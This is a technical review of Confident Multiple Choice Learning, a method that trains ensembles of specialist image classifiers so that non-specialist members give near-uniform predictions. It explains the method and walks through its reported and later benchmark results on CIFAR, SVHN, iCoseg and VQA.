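# Confident Multiple Choice Learning: training an ensemble of specialists that know when to abstain

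## Why averaging a group of specialist networks fails

Multiple choice learning (MCL) trains an ensemble, a set of neural networks whose predictions are combined into one answer, so that each network specialises in part of the data. For almost every input, at least one network has the right answer. The other networks are wrong with about the same confidence, so averaging the predictions obscures the specialist's answer. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee et al., 2017) introduces CMCL, which adds a penalty that pushes the non-specialists towards a uniform prediction, one that gives every class the same probability.

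### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it can name. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The ten probabilities sum to one, so a classifier might return 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and a total of 0.04 for the other eight classes. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

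Training adjusts the network to lower a loss on labelled examples. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.05 when this probability is 0.95, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss, but only if the network trains on that example. Most of MCL's problems arise because a network isn't penalized for confident mistakes on examples it doesn't train on.

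Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) summed over the classes, measures how spread out a prediction is. With ten classes it ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one class, to log 10 ≈ 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. A prediction that puts 0.97 on one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.20. Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct. Overconfidence means assigning high probability to predictions that are often wrong.

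### Why averaging usually helps

The argument for combining classifiers is that their errors cancel out. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of three classifiers with the same error rate and independent mistakes, whose majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If each errs 20% of the time, that happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The argument assumes that every classifier beats random guessing and that their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, the majority vote can have a higher error rate than the classifiers have on average, though never more than twice as high.

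The standard way to combine deep networks is an independent ensemble (IE), which trains several networks separately on all the data, from different random starting weights, and averages their output probabilities. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Stefan Lee et al., 2015) reports that four small networks combined this way reached 80.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.06% for one alone.

The same experiments showed how hard this simple recipe is to beat. Bagging, in which each member trains on a random resample of the data, gave 78.40%, mainly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Training the members jointly to make their average as accurate as possible did no better. It gave 79.32% when the networks averaged their raw scores and 77.10% when they averaged probabilities, about the level of a single network. Stefan Lee's group put much of this down to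 the averaging step, which sends an identical correction back to every member and so removes the differences that make averaging worthwhile. (Averaging probabilities also made the training numerically unstable.)

### Two ways to score an ensemble in training

MCL makes the members differ on purpose, by changing what the ensemble has to minimise. Take N training examples and M members, write fₘ(xᵢ) for the prediction of member m on example xᵢ, and let ℓ be the loss on a single prediction. The two objectives are:

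IE loss = Σᵢ Σₘ ℓ(yᵢ, fₘ(xᵢ))

Oracle loss = Σᵢ minₘ ℓ(yᵢ, fₘ(xᵢ))

Under the IE loss, every member has to do well on every example. Kimin Lee and colleagues point out that members with the same capacity would all give the same outputs if training found the true optimum. The useful variety in an independent ensemble therefore comes from imperfect training. Under the oracle loss, only the best member counts. The loss is named after an imaginary selector that can see the correct answer and always picks the member closest to it. If one network has a loss of 0.05 on an image and four others have a loss of 4.6 each, the IE loss for that image is 18.45 and the oracle loss is 0.05.

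### Where multiple choice learning came from

*Multiple Choice Learning* (Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli, 2012) introduced the idea for systems in which a person or a later program chooses among several outputs. A program that cuts an object out of a photograph can offer the user several cutouts to choose from. A translation system can pass a list of candidates to a later stage that re-ranks them. In both settings, the list only has to contain one good option. The usual practice had been to train a single model to give its best answer and then take its top few outputs, which were often nearly identical.

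Multiple choice learning trained several predictors by alternating two steps. It assigned each example to the predictor with the lowest current loss on it, then retrained each predictor on the examples assigned to it. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, with predictors in place of cluster centres. On 166 photographs from iCoseg, a dataset for separating foreground from background, the best cutout in its set of predictions was better than the best from rival methods. A test on protein structure gave a similar result.

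Guzman-Rivera and colleagues distinguished their approach from ordinary ensembles, which merge their outputs into one prediction. They also noted that their loss is zero once one prediction in the set is correct, however bad the others are. This hardly matters for a person choosing among six cutouts, who can reject five bad ones at a glance. They scored only the best output in each set and left the effect on users or later stages for future work.

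Retraining every predictor in every round is impractical for deep networks, which could take weeks to train once. In *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016) made the assignment part of stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network after each small batch of examples. Every batch passes through all the members, but each example updates only the member with the lowest loss on it. This ran five times faster than the 2012 procedure with five rounds of retraining. On CIFAR-10, most of the classes ended up divided among the four members of one ensemble, without anyone specifying the split. In a captioning test, four independently trained networks all produced the same sentence about a man riding a wave, while the MCL ensemble produced four different sentences.

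Those 2016 results were all oracle scores, which were fair for MCL's intended use. MCL is still used that way. *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling* (Letzelter, Malard and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models so that one model offers several plausible captions or translations, without averaging them.

Specialist networks perform poorly when the system must give one answer and has no selector to choose among them. This problem had already appeared in the 2015 experiments, where four MCL networks on CIFAR-10 had an oracle accuracy of 93.10%, against 89.78% for the independent ensemble. When the networks' predictions were averaged, accuracy was 28.38% for the MCL networks and 80.72% for the independent ensemble. Stefan Lee's group attributed the drop to extreme specialisation and tried mixing the MCL loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which gained about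 1% over the standard ensemble.

### Low oracle error, high top-1 error

Kimin Lee and colleagues at KAIST studied the gap between two error rates. Oracle error is the share of test examples that no member of the ensemble classifies correctly. Top-1 error is the share that the ensemble gets wrong when it picks the class with the highest average probability. The group compared the two on CIFAR-10, using deliberately small networks with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer each, and averaged the error rates over five repeats.

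| Ensemble | Members | Oracle error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (IE) | 5 | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| MCL | 5 | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| Independent (IE) | 10 | 9.26% | 15.34% |
| MCL | 10 | 0.00% | 76.88% |

With five members, MCL cut the oracle error by more than half but roughly quadrupled the top-1 error. With ten members, at least one was right on every test image, but their averaged prediction was wrong on three images in four. Five 20-layer residual networks, a larger and much stronger design, had the same problem under MCL, with an oracle error of 2.47% and a top-1 error of 53.37%.

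The class-by-class accuracies from one five-member MCL ensemble show what the members had become.

| Member | Classes it classified well | Accuracy on every other class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | dog 97.0%, truck 97.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | airplane 93.6%, automobile 96.1%, cat 95.6% | 0.0% |
| 4 | deer 97.5%, ship 97.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | frog 97.7%, horse 97.2% | 0.0% |

Each class has exactly one specialist, whereas members of the independent ensemble scored between 66.1% and 91.7% on every class. I don't think the specialists' high scores show better recognition. Member 2 mostly had to tell dogs from trucks, which is far easier than telling dogs from cats. Member 1's row is almost exactly what a network would score by labelling every picture "bird", and training only on birds would not push a network toward any other answer.

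Oracle error makes MCL look better than it is, because it counts an image as correct if any network labels it correctly. Ten networks that each always predicted a different one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, without looking at the image, would have an oracle error of 0.00%. In experiments from 2015, Stefan Lee's group split the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random among four networks and trained each network on its own labels. Over 100 such splits, the mean oracle accuracy was 91.83%, so an arbitrary division of the labels was enough to produce more than half of MCL's gain over the independent ensemble.

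### Why the non-specialists are so confident

An MCL member can be confident even on classes it never learned. Kimin Lee and colleagues plotted the entropy of one member's predictions on the test images, separating the classes on which it scored above 90% from the rest. Entropy was low for both groups. If the member's predictions had been close to uniform on the classes it had not learned, its errors there would have done little harm to the average.

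The training rule explains much of this. When MCL assigns a truck image to member 2, the other four members get no update from it, so nothing lowers their confidence on trucks. Deep networks already tend to be overconfident, and under MCL each member misses the examples that would have corrected this.

Recent theory suggests that the problem is more than an accident of training. Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026), in *Compote*, study the same winner-takes-all loss in recommender systems, where the "classes" are products a customer might choose next. Let q(y) be the true probability of answer y for a given input. At the optimum, they prove, the possible answers split into separate groups, one per member, and member m predicts

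pₘ(y) = q(y) / Qₘ for answers in its own group, and 0 for all others,

where Qₘ is the total true probability of the group. The division by Qₘ does the damage. Suppose an image is almost certainly a truck, and one member's group contains only bird and frog, with true probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. That member's ideal output is 0.75 for bird and 0.25 for frog. A chance of four in a thousand has become a certainty, and the output carries no trace of how small Qₘ was.

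A plain average would still recover the true probabilities if every group had the same total probability Qₘ. On a clear photograph, one group has nearly all the probability, so this condition fails on images that should be easy to classify. The theorem describes an ideal optimum, which the CIFAR-10 networks only approximate. The recommender in *Compote* came fairly close to it on one dataset, where each member placed between 91.5% and 93.7% of its probability inside its own group.

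In *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023), Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues describe the same fault as over-representation of rare outcomes. They list it as one of MCL's two main weaknesses. The other is collapse, in which one member wins nearly every example and the others stay almost untrained.

### A worked example

Suppose five members classify a picture of a truck into one of ten classes. The truck specialist gives truck a probability of 0.95. Two other members have both learned automobiles and give automobile 0.97. (MCL assigns individual examples to members, so two members can share a class.) One of the remaining two gives cat 0.97, and the other gives bird 0.97. Each member spreads its leftover probability evenly over the other nine classes.

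| Member | Truck (correct) | Automobile | Cat | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck specialist | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Non-specialist A | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Non-specialist B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Non-specialist C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Non-specialist D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Automobile wins by two to one, and truck comes fourth. The top-1 answer is wrong, but the oracle error on this image is zero because one member got it right.

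The average can be wrong even when no two members agree on the wrong class. In the ensemble with the class-by-class accuracies above, no two members shared a class, so the most confident member decided the answer, and a wrong 0.97 on cat would beat a correct 0.95 on truck. Confidence did carry some information about which member to trust. Averaging five MCL members gave the right answer about 40% of the time, whereas those accuracies imply that picking a member at random would give it about 19% of the time. The independent ensemble was right 85% of the time.

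A better specialist would not help either. It counts for only one fifth of the average, so even if it gave truck a probability of 1.00, the average for truck would rise only to about 0.20, still far below automobile. With ten members, it would count for only a tenth. Any fix has to change the predictions in the other four rows of the table.

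## How to train the ensemble, and the choices at each step

On each image, CMCL trains the winning member on the label, as MCL does, and the other members towards a uniform prediction.

### The confident oracle loss

Write Pₘ(xᵢ) for the probabilities that member m predicts on example xᵢ. Let vᵢₘ be 1 if member m has to learn the label of that example, and 0 otherwise. Kimin Lee and colleagues define

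Confident oracle loss = min over v of Σᵢ Σₘ [ vᵢₘ ℓ(yᵢ, Pₘ(xᵢ)) + β (1 − vᵢₘ) KL(U‖Pₘ(xᵢ)) ], with Σₘ vᵢₘ = K for every example.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the label. The second is the uniformity penalty, weighted by β. The overlap parameter K is the number of members that learn each example, and K is 1 in the basic version. Setting β to 0 and K to 1 recovers MCL's oracle loss.

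The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution U to the prediction P. With C classes it works out as

KL(U‖P) = −log C − (1/C) Σ log P(y), summed over the classes.

The penalty is zero when every class gets probability 1/C. For a ten-class prediction that puts 0.97 on one class and spreads the rest evenly, it is 2.83. The formula averages the logarithms of all the probabilities, so the penalty grows without limit as any one of them approaches zero.

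### One training batch

The small networks from the 2017 experiments trained on batches of 64 images. With five members and K = 1, one batch goes as follows:

1. Every member predicts every image, which makes 320 predictions.
2. For each image and each member, the program computes the total loss if that member learned the label and the other four took the penalty.
3. The program assigns the image to the member with the lowest total.
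4. The assigned member gets an update from the cross-entropy on the label. Each of the other four gets an update from β times its penalty.

The batch produces 64 updates towards labels and 256 towards uniform predictions. The next batch starts again with fresh assignments.

CMCL takes this batch-by-batch schedule from the 2016 stochastic version of MCL by Stefan Lee and colleagues. Full rounds of retraining in the 2012 procedure never increase the loss, but the batch-by-batch schedule doesn't guarantee this. Kimin Lee and colleagues report that training CMCL takes almost the same amount of computation as training MCL or an independent ensemble. CMCL is closer to the independent ensemble, since both use every image to update every member, while MCL only needs to update the winner.

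### Which member learns the example

The assignment in step 3 differs from MCL's, and the difference is easy to miss. Write ℓₘ for member m's loss on the label and KLₘ for its uniformity penalty. If member m learns the label, the total for that image is

ℓₘ + β Σⱼ≠ₘ KLⱼ = (ℓₘ − β KLₘ) + β Σⱼ KLⱼ.

The last sum runs over all members, so it is the same whichever one wins. CMCL therefore picks the member with the lowest ℓₘ − β KLₘ, where β KLₘ is the penalty that the member would incur by losing. MCL uses only ℓₘ to pick the winner.

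As a result, a confident member can beat a more accurate one. Take three classes, of which the first is correct, and set β to 1:

| Member | Prediction | Loss on the label | Uniformity penalty | Total if this member learns the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 2.36 |
| B | 0.48, 0.519, 0.001 | 0.73 | 1.67 | 0.79 |

MCL would choose member A, which has the lower loss and the right answer, but CMCL chooses B, whose top class is wrong. Training then pushes B towards the correct label and A towards the uniform distribution. "Confident" has an odd meaning here, because the two members' highest probabilities are almost equal. B's large penalty comes mostly from the 0.001 on the third class.

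Cases like this should matter most early in training, before the members have specialised. In the truck example from the previous section, the specialist gives truck 0.95 and scores −2.32 on ℓₘ − β KLₘ with β at 1. A uniform member scores 2.30, and a member that gives automobile 0.97 scores 2.87. The lowest score wins, so the specialist wins easily. Without the specialist, the winner would depend on β. Raising β to 1.25 lowers the confidently wrong member's score to 2.16, so it would beat the uniform one. Training on the label would then correct its mistake, but this assignment rule also favours members that are already confident, and winning makes them more confident.

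*Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning* (Kim, Jung and Park, 2021) reports that in its variant of CMCL, a large β made some members specialise in all the images and others in none. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the oracle error on CIFAR-10 from 2.38% to 5.81%, with the other settings fixed. The variant's penalty has a different form, so these values of β do not carry over to CMCL. In the 2017 class-by-class results for CMCL, each of the five members classified exactly two classes well, with accuracies between 91.7% and 99.2%, and every class had a specialist.

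Kim and colleagues trained small CMCL ensembles and found that after ten epochs (passes through the training data), about 2–3% of the images in each class were still going to a member that did not specialise in that class. They treated these assignments as noise, so they counted assignments over the first few epochs and then fixed each class's specialists permanently. In their own variant, this cut the oracle error from 3.42% to 2.54% and the top-1 error from 12.42% to 11.63%.

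The 2017 pseudocode covers only K = 1. For larger K, the same algebra applies to each assigned member separately, so the best choice is the K members with the lowest ℓₘ − β KLₘ. Kim and colleagues' pseudocode uses the corresponding rule for their variant.

### What the average looks like afterwards

With four uniform non-specialists, the truck example comes out right:

| Member | Truck (correct) | Each other class |
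|---|---|---|
| Truck specialist | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Four non-specialists | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Truck now wins by more than three to one, where before it came fourth. The specialist's prediction has not changed at all.

The winning probability is low, though, and it has to be. If the K assigned members give the correct class a probability of 1 and the other M − K are exactly uniform, the average for that class is

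(K + (M − K)/C) / M.

For K = 1, M = 5 and C = 10, this ceiling is 0.28, and with ten members it falls to 0.19. Small CMCL ensembles of these sizes were right on about 85% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A calibrated probability would match that accuracy, but the averaged probability is far too low. A larger K raises the ceiling, which with five members is 0.46 at K = 2 and 0.82 at K = 4.

Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they trained CMCL on just dogs and airplanes. With two classes and one specialist for each, the ensemble's confidence has a ceiling of 0.75, and it did cluster near that value. Their alternative adds an extra class for images outside a model's specialty. Non-specialists assign their probability to this class, and the program deletes it before averaging and rescaling. Confidence rose to nearly 1, while the top-1 error hardly changed, at 3.12% against 3.21% for CMCL, a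 difference of about two of the 2,000 test images.

Arithmetic can correct much of the problem without retraining. If the non-specialists' predictions really are uniform, they add a known constant of (M − K)/(CM) to every class's average probability. Subtracting 0.08 from the truck's 0.27 and multiplying by five recovers the specialist's 0.95. Another option is to replace the plain average. *Versatile Multiple Choice Learning and Its Application to Vision Computing* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trains an additional "choice network" that learns how much to rely on each specialist.

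With K = 1, a single overconfident member can also reverse the plain average's answer. If one of the four non-specialists wrongly gives automobile 0.97 while the other three stay uniform, automobile averages 0.255 and truck 0.251.

### Feature sharing

Kimin Lee's group attribute such overconfident errors to the features each network learns. A network trained only to tell frogs from roses might rely on colour alone, and would then classify a red apple as a rose with high confidence. Specialists are more prone to this than members of an independent ensemble because each learns labels for only part of the data, on average a fifth when K = 1 and the ensemble has five members.

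Feature sharing mixes the members' early features, the numbers that a network computes from an image in its first layers. Write hₘ for the features of member m at one layer, Wₘ for its weights at the next layer and φ for the activation function. The next layer then computes

φ( Wₘ ( hₘ + Σₙ≠ₘ σₙₘ ⋆ hₙ ) ).

Here σₙₘ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⋆ multiplies element by element. Each entry of the mask is 1 with probability 0.7, so about 70% of another member's features get through each time. This works like dropout, which switches off random units during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on any of them.

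Sharing makes the members more alike, but an ensemble gains from members that make different mistakes. Kimin Lee and colleagues limit this effect by using the random masks and by sharing at only one low layer, just before the first pooling step (which shrinks the image's feature map). Sharing low layers had already worked in 2015, when Stefan Lee and colleagues found that ensembles whose members shared their first one or two layers outperformed fully separate networks.

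Even so, feature sharing mixes the members heavily. If all five members produce features of similar size, only about a quarter (1 part in 3.8) of what enters a member's next layer is its own. With ten members, it is about a seventh. Running the truck specialist alone now requires the early layers of the other four, so nobody can drop a member or store it on a separate machine without changing the rest. It is also no longer exactly true that each member trains independently once the assignments are fixed. The pseudocode omits feature sharing, so it does not show whether one member's mistakes also update the early layers of the others.

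### Stochastic labelling

The second addition changes how the non-specialists learn to make uniform predictions. For each image that a member does not have to learn, the program draws a label uniformly at random and trains the member on it as if it were correct. Because the labels are random, the member minimizes its expected loss by giving every class the same probability.

The only part of KL(U‖P) that depends on the network is −(1/C) Σ log P(y), the average cross-entropy over all possible labels. The cross-entropy gradient for a label drawn uniformly at random is therefore an unbiased estimate of the KL gradient.

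Training on random labels instead of the KL term seems to save little computation in a classifier, although Confident Multiple Choice Learning presents it as more efficient to implement and compute. The gradient of KL(U‖P) with respect to the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities is simply P − U, where P is the predicted distribution and U is the uniform one. With ten classes, that means subtracting 0.1 from each probability. A random label gives P minus a vector with a single 1 in it, which takes about as much computation. Both methods then need the same backward pass through the network, which accounts for nearly all of the computation. Random labels are convenient in practice because ordinary training code, which expects a label for every image, needs no new loss function.

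The noise from random labels might be more useful than the computation they save. When a non-specialist's prediction is already uniform, the exact gradient is zero, so the member isn't updated. A random label still changes its weights, in a direction that varies with the label. Kimin Lee and colleagues say stochastic labelling has a regularising effect, meaning it keeps the networks from fitting the training data too closely.

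In the code released by Lee and colleagues, the option `cmcl_v0` uses the exact gradient from the pseudocode, and `cmcl_v1` uses the random labels. The example command in the code's instructions uses `cmcl_v0`, but most of the paper's reported results use random labels, so anyone who copies the command will train a slightly different method.

### What each component contributes

The 2017 paper adds the components one at a time, using five small networks on CIFAR-10 with K = 1.

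| Ensemble | Oracle error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (IE) | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| MCL | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| CMCL, new loss only | 4.49% | 15.65% |
| CMCL with feature sharing | 5.12% | 14.83% |
| CMCL with feature sharing and stochastic labelling | 3.32% | 14.78% |

The new loss accounts for almost all of CMCL's improvement over MCL. It lowers top-1 error by about 45 points and leaves oracle error nearly unchanged. With the new loss alone, though, top-1 error is still 0.31 points higher than the independent ensemble's. CMCL beats that ensemble only when feature sharing lowers the error by another 0.82 points.

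This makes the comparison with the independent ensemble less clear than it looks, because the independent ensemble in the table has no feature sharing. The paper does test that combination with larger networks, where sharing helps the independent ensemble too. Feature sharing also helped when Kim and colleagues tried it inside their own method, with five 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. It lowered the top-1 error from 11.63% to 10.34%, while giving the members identical weights in their first layers lowered it to 10.91%. Their own way of merging features, which learns what to combine, lowered it to 9.74%.

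Stochastic labelling lowered the top-1 error by 0.05 points, or five test images in 10,000. The paper doesn't report the spread across its five runs, but when Kim and colleagues trained larger CMCL ensembles on the same dataset, the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 to 0.29 points, so a gain of 0.05 is too small to count as evidence. The drop in oracle error from 5.12% to 3.32% is much larger and probably real, but the paper never tests stochastic labelling without feature sharing, so the effect might depend on having both.

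### Choosing K and β

Letting K members learn each example gives every specialist more data. It also makes the average sturdier. With two truck specialists, the single slip that put automobile ahead earlier would leave truck winning by 0.42 to 0.24. At K = M every member learns every label and the method becomes an ordinary ensemble. The 2017 experiments tried K from 1 to 4 with the same small networks, using both additions for CMCL:

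| K | MCL top-1, 5 members | CMCL top-1, 5 members | CMCL oracle, 5 members | MCL top-1, 10 members | CMCL top-1, 10 members | CMCL oracle, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.40% | 14.78% | 3.32% | 76.88% | 14.28% | 1.96% |
| 2 | 20.66% | 14.25% | 3.69% | 49.31% | 13.95% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 16.24% | 14.38% | 4.38% | 22.63% | 14.00% | 1.53% |
| 4 | 15.65% | 14.49% | 5.82% | 17.61% | 13.94% | 1.73% |

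The independent ensemble scored 15.34% with either five or ten members, so CMCL beat it at every K. CMCL's best settings were ahead by 1.09 points with five members and 1.40 with ten.

Overlap alone, with no penalty, lowered MCL's top-1 error with five members to 15.65%, the same error CMCL's new loss achieved at K = 1 without the additions. So the uniformity penalty isn't the only way to fix overconfident specialists. But the penalty works at any K, whereas MCL with ten members still had an error of 17.61% at K = 4.

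K made little difference to CMCL here. With ten members, the results for K = 2, 3 and 4 lie within six test images of each other. K matters far more for stronger networks and harder datasets. When Kim and colleagues trained CMCL with five GoogLeNets, which are larger networks, raising K from 1 to 4 cut the top-1 error from 10.08% to 7.23% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each, the same change cut the error from 50.43% to 33.06%. With K = 1, each of the five networks learns the labels of about one image in five, which is probably too few on Tiny-ImageNet.

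There is less evidence on β. For the larger networks, Kimin Lee and colleagues tried β at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 with K at 2, 3 and 4, and kept the best of the fifteen combinations for each network. They do not report how the error changed with β, and they do not mention using separate validation images to choose the combination. If they chose it on the test images, this gave CMCL a small advantage, since an independent ensemble has neither setting to tune.

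β and K also interact. For each image, K members learn the label and the other M − K take the penalty, so the penalty's weight relative to the label is β(M − K)/K. With β = 0.75 and five members, that weight is 3 when K is 1 and about 0.19 when K is 4. The example command in the released code uses these values with K = 4, so the penalty plays a fairly small part.

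## How well it works: the 2017 results and later tests

In the 2017 tests, the full version of CMCL beat the independent ensemble every time. Later results were mixed, and CMCL often lost on datasets with many classes and few images per class.

### Five larger networks

Kimin Lee and colleagues tested three larger designs: a 20-layer residual network (ResNet), an 18-layer GoogLeNet and a 17-layer VGGNet. They trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits with 26,032 test images. The top-1 errors are averages over five runs.

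| Network | Dataset | One network | Independent ensemble | CMCL | Fewer wrong test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 14.03% | 10.18% | 8.75% | 143 |
| GoogLeNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10.15% | 7.97% | 7.51% | 46 |
| VGGNet-17 | CIFAR-10 | 10.65% | 8.21% | 7.83% | 38 |
| ResNet-20 | SVHN | 5.31% | 3.94% | 3.68% | 68 |
| GoogLeNet-18 | SVHN | 4.59% | 3.60% | 3.44% | 42 |
| VGGNet-17 | SVHN | 5.22% | 4.10% | 3.92% | 47 |

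With ResNets, CMCL reduced the error rate relative to an independent ensemble by 14.05% on CIFAR-10 and 6.60% on SVHN, according to the abstract. On CIFAR-10, the independent ensemble got 1,018 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and CMCL got 875 wrong. With the other two designs, the relative reduction was 4% to 6%. Plain MCL got 38% to 53% of the images wrong in these tests.

CMCL improved ResNet, the weakest network, the most. Even with CMCL, the five ResNets made more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than five GoogLeNets or five VGGNets trained independently. Switching from ResNets to GoogLeNets would have lowered the error by 2.21 points, while adopting CMCL lowered it by 1.43, though this comparison ignores differences in network size and training compute.

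The members of these ensembles also overlapped a good deal. K was always at least 2, so at least two of the five members learned each image's label.

### Separating foreground from background

The 2017 paper also tested CMCL on iCoseg, where a network labels each pixel of a photograph as foreground or background. The error rate is the share of wrong pixels. The small, four-layer networks worked on images shrunk to 75 × 125 pixels.

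Here the ensemble took its whole output for each image from the member with the lowest pixel-wise entropy, rather than averaging the members' predictions. This rule suits CMCL because a non-specialist should be close to 50–50 on every pixel, which gives it high entropy. With five members, CMCL's error was up to 6.77% lower, in relative terms, than the independent ensemble's. One member had specialised in pictures of a lobster and another in pictures of a duck.

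That number is weaker evidence than the classification results. iCoseg has 643 images, so a 20% test set holds at most about 130. The images come in 38 groups of related pictures, and the random split put 80% of each group into training, so a model specializing in ducks had been trained on pictures related to the ducks in the test set. According to the supplement, the group reported "the best test result" for each method, which tends to make all of them look better than they are.

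Kim and colleagues later ran CMCL on the same dataset. A five-member CMCL ensemble had a pixel error of 10.58%, against 11.82% for MCL and 15.05% for a single network. The test did not include an independent ensemble, so it can't confirm the 2017 gain over one.

### How much of the 2017 gain came from CMCL?

Some of the classification gain probably came from tuning, since Kimin Lee and colleagues kept the best of fifteen combinations of β and K for each larger network, apparently without separate validation images. Kim and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of this advantage. CMCL's error in those runs had a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.26 points, so the mean of five runs would vary by about 0.1 points. Even if all fifteen combinations were equally good, the best result would look 0.15 to 0.2 points better than the average one by chance. That is around 40% to 50% of the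 gain for the VGGNets and GoogLeNets, but only a small part of the gain for the ResNets.

Feature sharing matters more for the ResNets. When the independent ensemble also used it, with ten ResNets for each method, CMCL's relative advantage was 6.11%. The 14.05% figure is for five networks, so comparing the two doesn't show exactly how much of the gain comes from feature sharing, but it suggests that a large part does. However, CMCL's error kept falling with more networks, while the error of the independent ensemble with feature sharing stayed about the same.

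All of the networks were trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. The later CIFAR tests of CMCL also omitted it. Augmentation usually lowers error, so these experiments don't show whether CMCL still helps networks trained with it.

### Specialists that learn too little

*Learning to Specialize with Knowledge Distillation for Visual Question Answering* (Mun, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tried CMCL on a harder task, answering written questions about pictures. Two of CMCL's inventors, Kimin Lee and Jinwoo Shin, were co-authors.

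On VQA v2.0, a dataset of questions about real photographs, a single network reached 63.42% accuracy and an ensemble of five independent networks reached 65.27%. CMCL reached 64.99% with K = 3, and MCL reached 64.94%. CMCL kept most of the independent ensemble's gain over a single network but did not exceed it.

CMCL did somewhat better on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. With an attention-based network, the independent ensemble scored 85.23%, and CMCL scored 83.99%, 84.83% and 86.18% at K = 1, 2 and 3. With a simpler network, CMCL scored about a point lower than the independent ensemble at K = 1 and less than half a point higher at K = 2 and K = 3.

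CMCL does much worse on image classification with CIFAR-100 in the same paper. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has 500 images. The table gives top-1 accuracy for ensembles of five models.

| Method | ResNet-20, K = 1 | ResNet-20, K = 3 | VGGNet-17, K = 1 | VGGNet-17, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble (no K) | 64.60% | 64.60% | 68.43% | 68.43% |
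| MCL | 56.40% | 61.28% | 51.94% | 67.30% |
| CMCL without feature sharing | 48.67% | 58.13% | 57.27% | 67.44% |
| CMCL with feature sharing | 56.30% | 63.78% | 60.85% | 67.94% |
| MCL with knowledge distillation | 65.27% | 65.60% | 68.75% | 68.80% |

A single ResNet-20 scored 53.98%, so five CMCL networks without feature sharing did worse at K = 1 than one ordinary network. They also did worse than MCL, so the uniformity penalty itself was harmful there, although it helped the VGGNets. More overlap and feature sharing closed most of the gap with the independent ensemble, but CMCL never matched it.

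Mun and colleagues blame a shortage of data. Each member learns the labels of only some examples, and CMCL trains it to give no answer on the rest. This is especially harmful when knowledge from one example helps with another. For example, if one member learns from "what is the color of umbrella?" and another from "how many people are wearing glasses?", neither is well prepared for a question about the colour of the glasses.

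The paper shows one such failure on a CLEVR counting question. CMCL's non-specialists gave nearly uniform predictions, as intended, but the specialist was wrong. In an independent ensemble, other members might have outvoted it.

Their remedy, MCL with knowledge distillation, first trains five generalists on all the data, then trains five specialists. In the question-answering tests, each specialist starts from one of the generalists. Members assigned to an example learn its label, and each of the others learns to match its own generalist's prediction. The loss therefore uses KL(P_base‖P) instead of KL(U‖P), where P_base is the generalist's prediction and a temperature setting adjusts how spread out both predictions are. The method beat the independent ensemble in every reported test, scoring 65.67% on VQA v2.0, but it needs a second round of training.

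Distillation also gives up most of the specialisation that MCL was designed to produce. On CLEVR, with the attention-based network and K = 1, at least one member was right on 98.67% of questions under MCL, 95.38% under distillation, 94.93% with an independent ensemble and 91.55% under CMCL. Four of the five distilled members favoured distinct types of question, but together they covered barely more questions than the independent ensemble's generalists.

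A conference reviewer of *Learning to Specialize with Knowledge Distillation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) asked how the group had set the penalty weight, since it reported CLEVR results on the validation set. The published paper gives weights of 50 for CLEVR and 5,000 for VQA v2.0, chosen from "empirical observations", for its own method. The main text doesn't give CMCL's β, so it is hard to know how well the group tuned it. Another reviewer noted that the improvement over the independent ensemble was much smaller on VQA v2.0.

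### Replacing "no idea" with "not mine"

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2021, testing ensembles of five models on three datasets with K from 1 to 4. The table shows top-1 errors averaged over three runs, with their own method, auxiliary-class MCL, in the last column.

| Dataset | Network | Independent ensemble | CMCL | Auxiliary-class MCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGGNet-16 | 8.26% | 7.72% | 7.24% |
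| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 10.00% | 8.13% | 7.42% |
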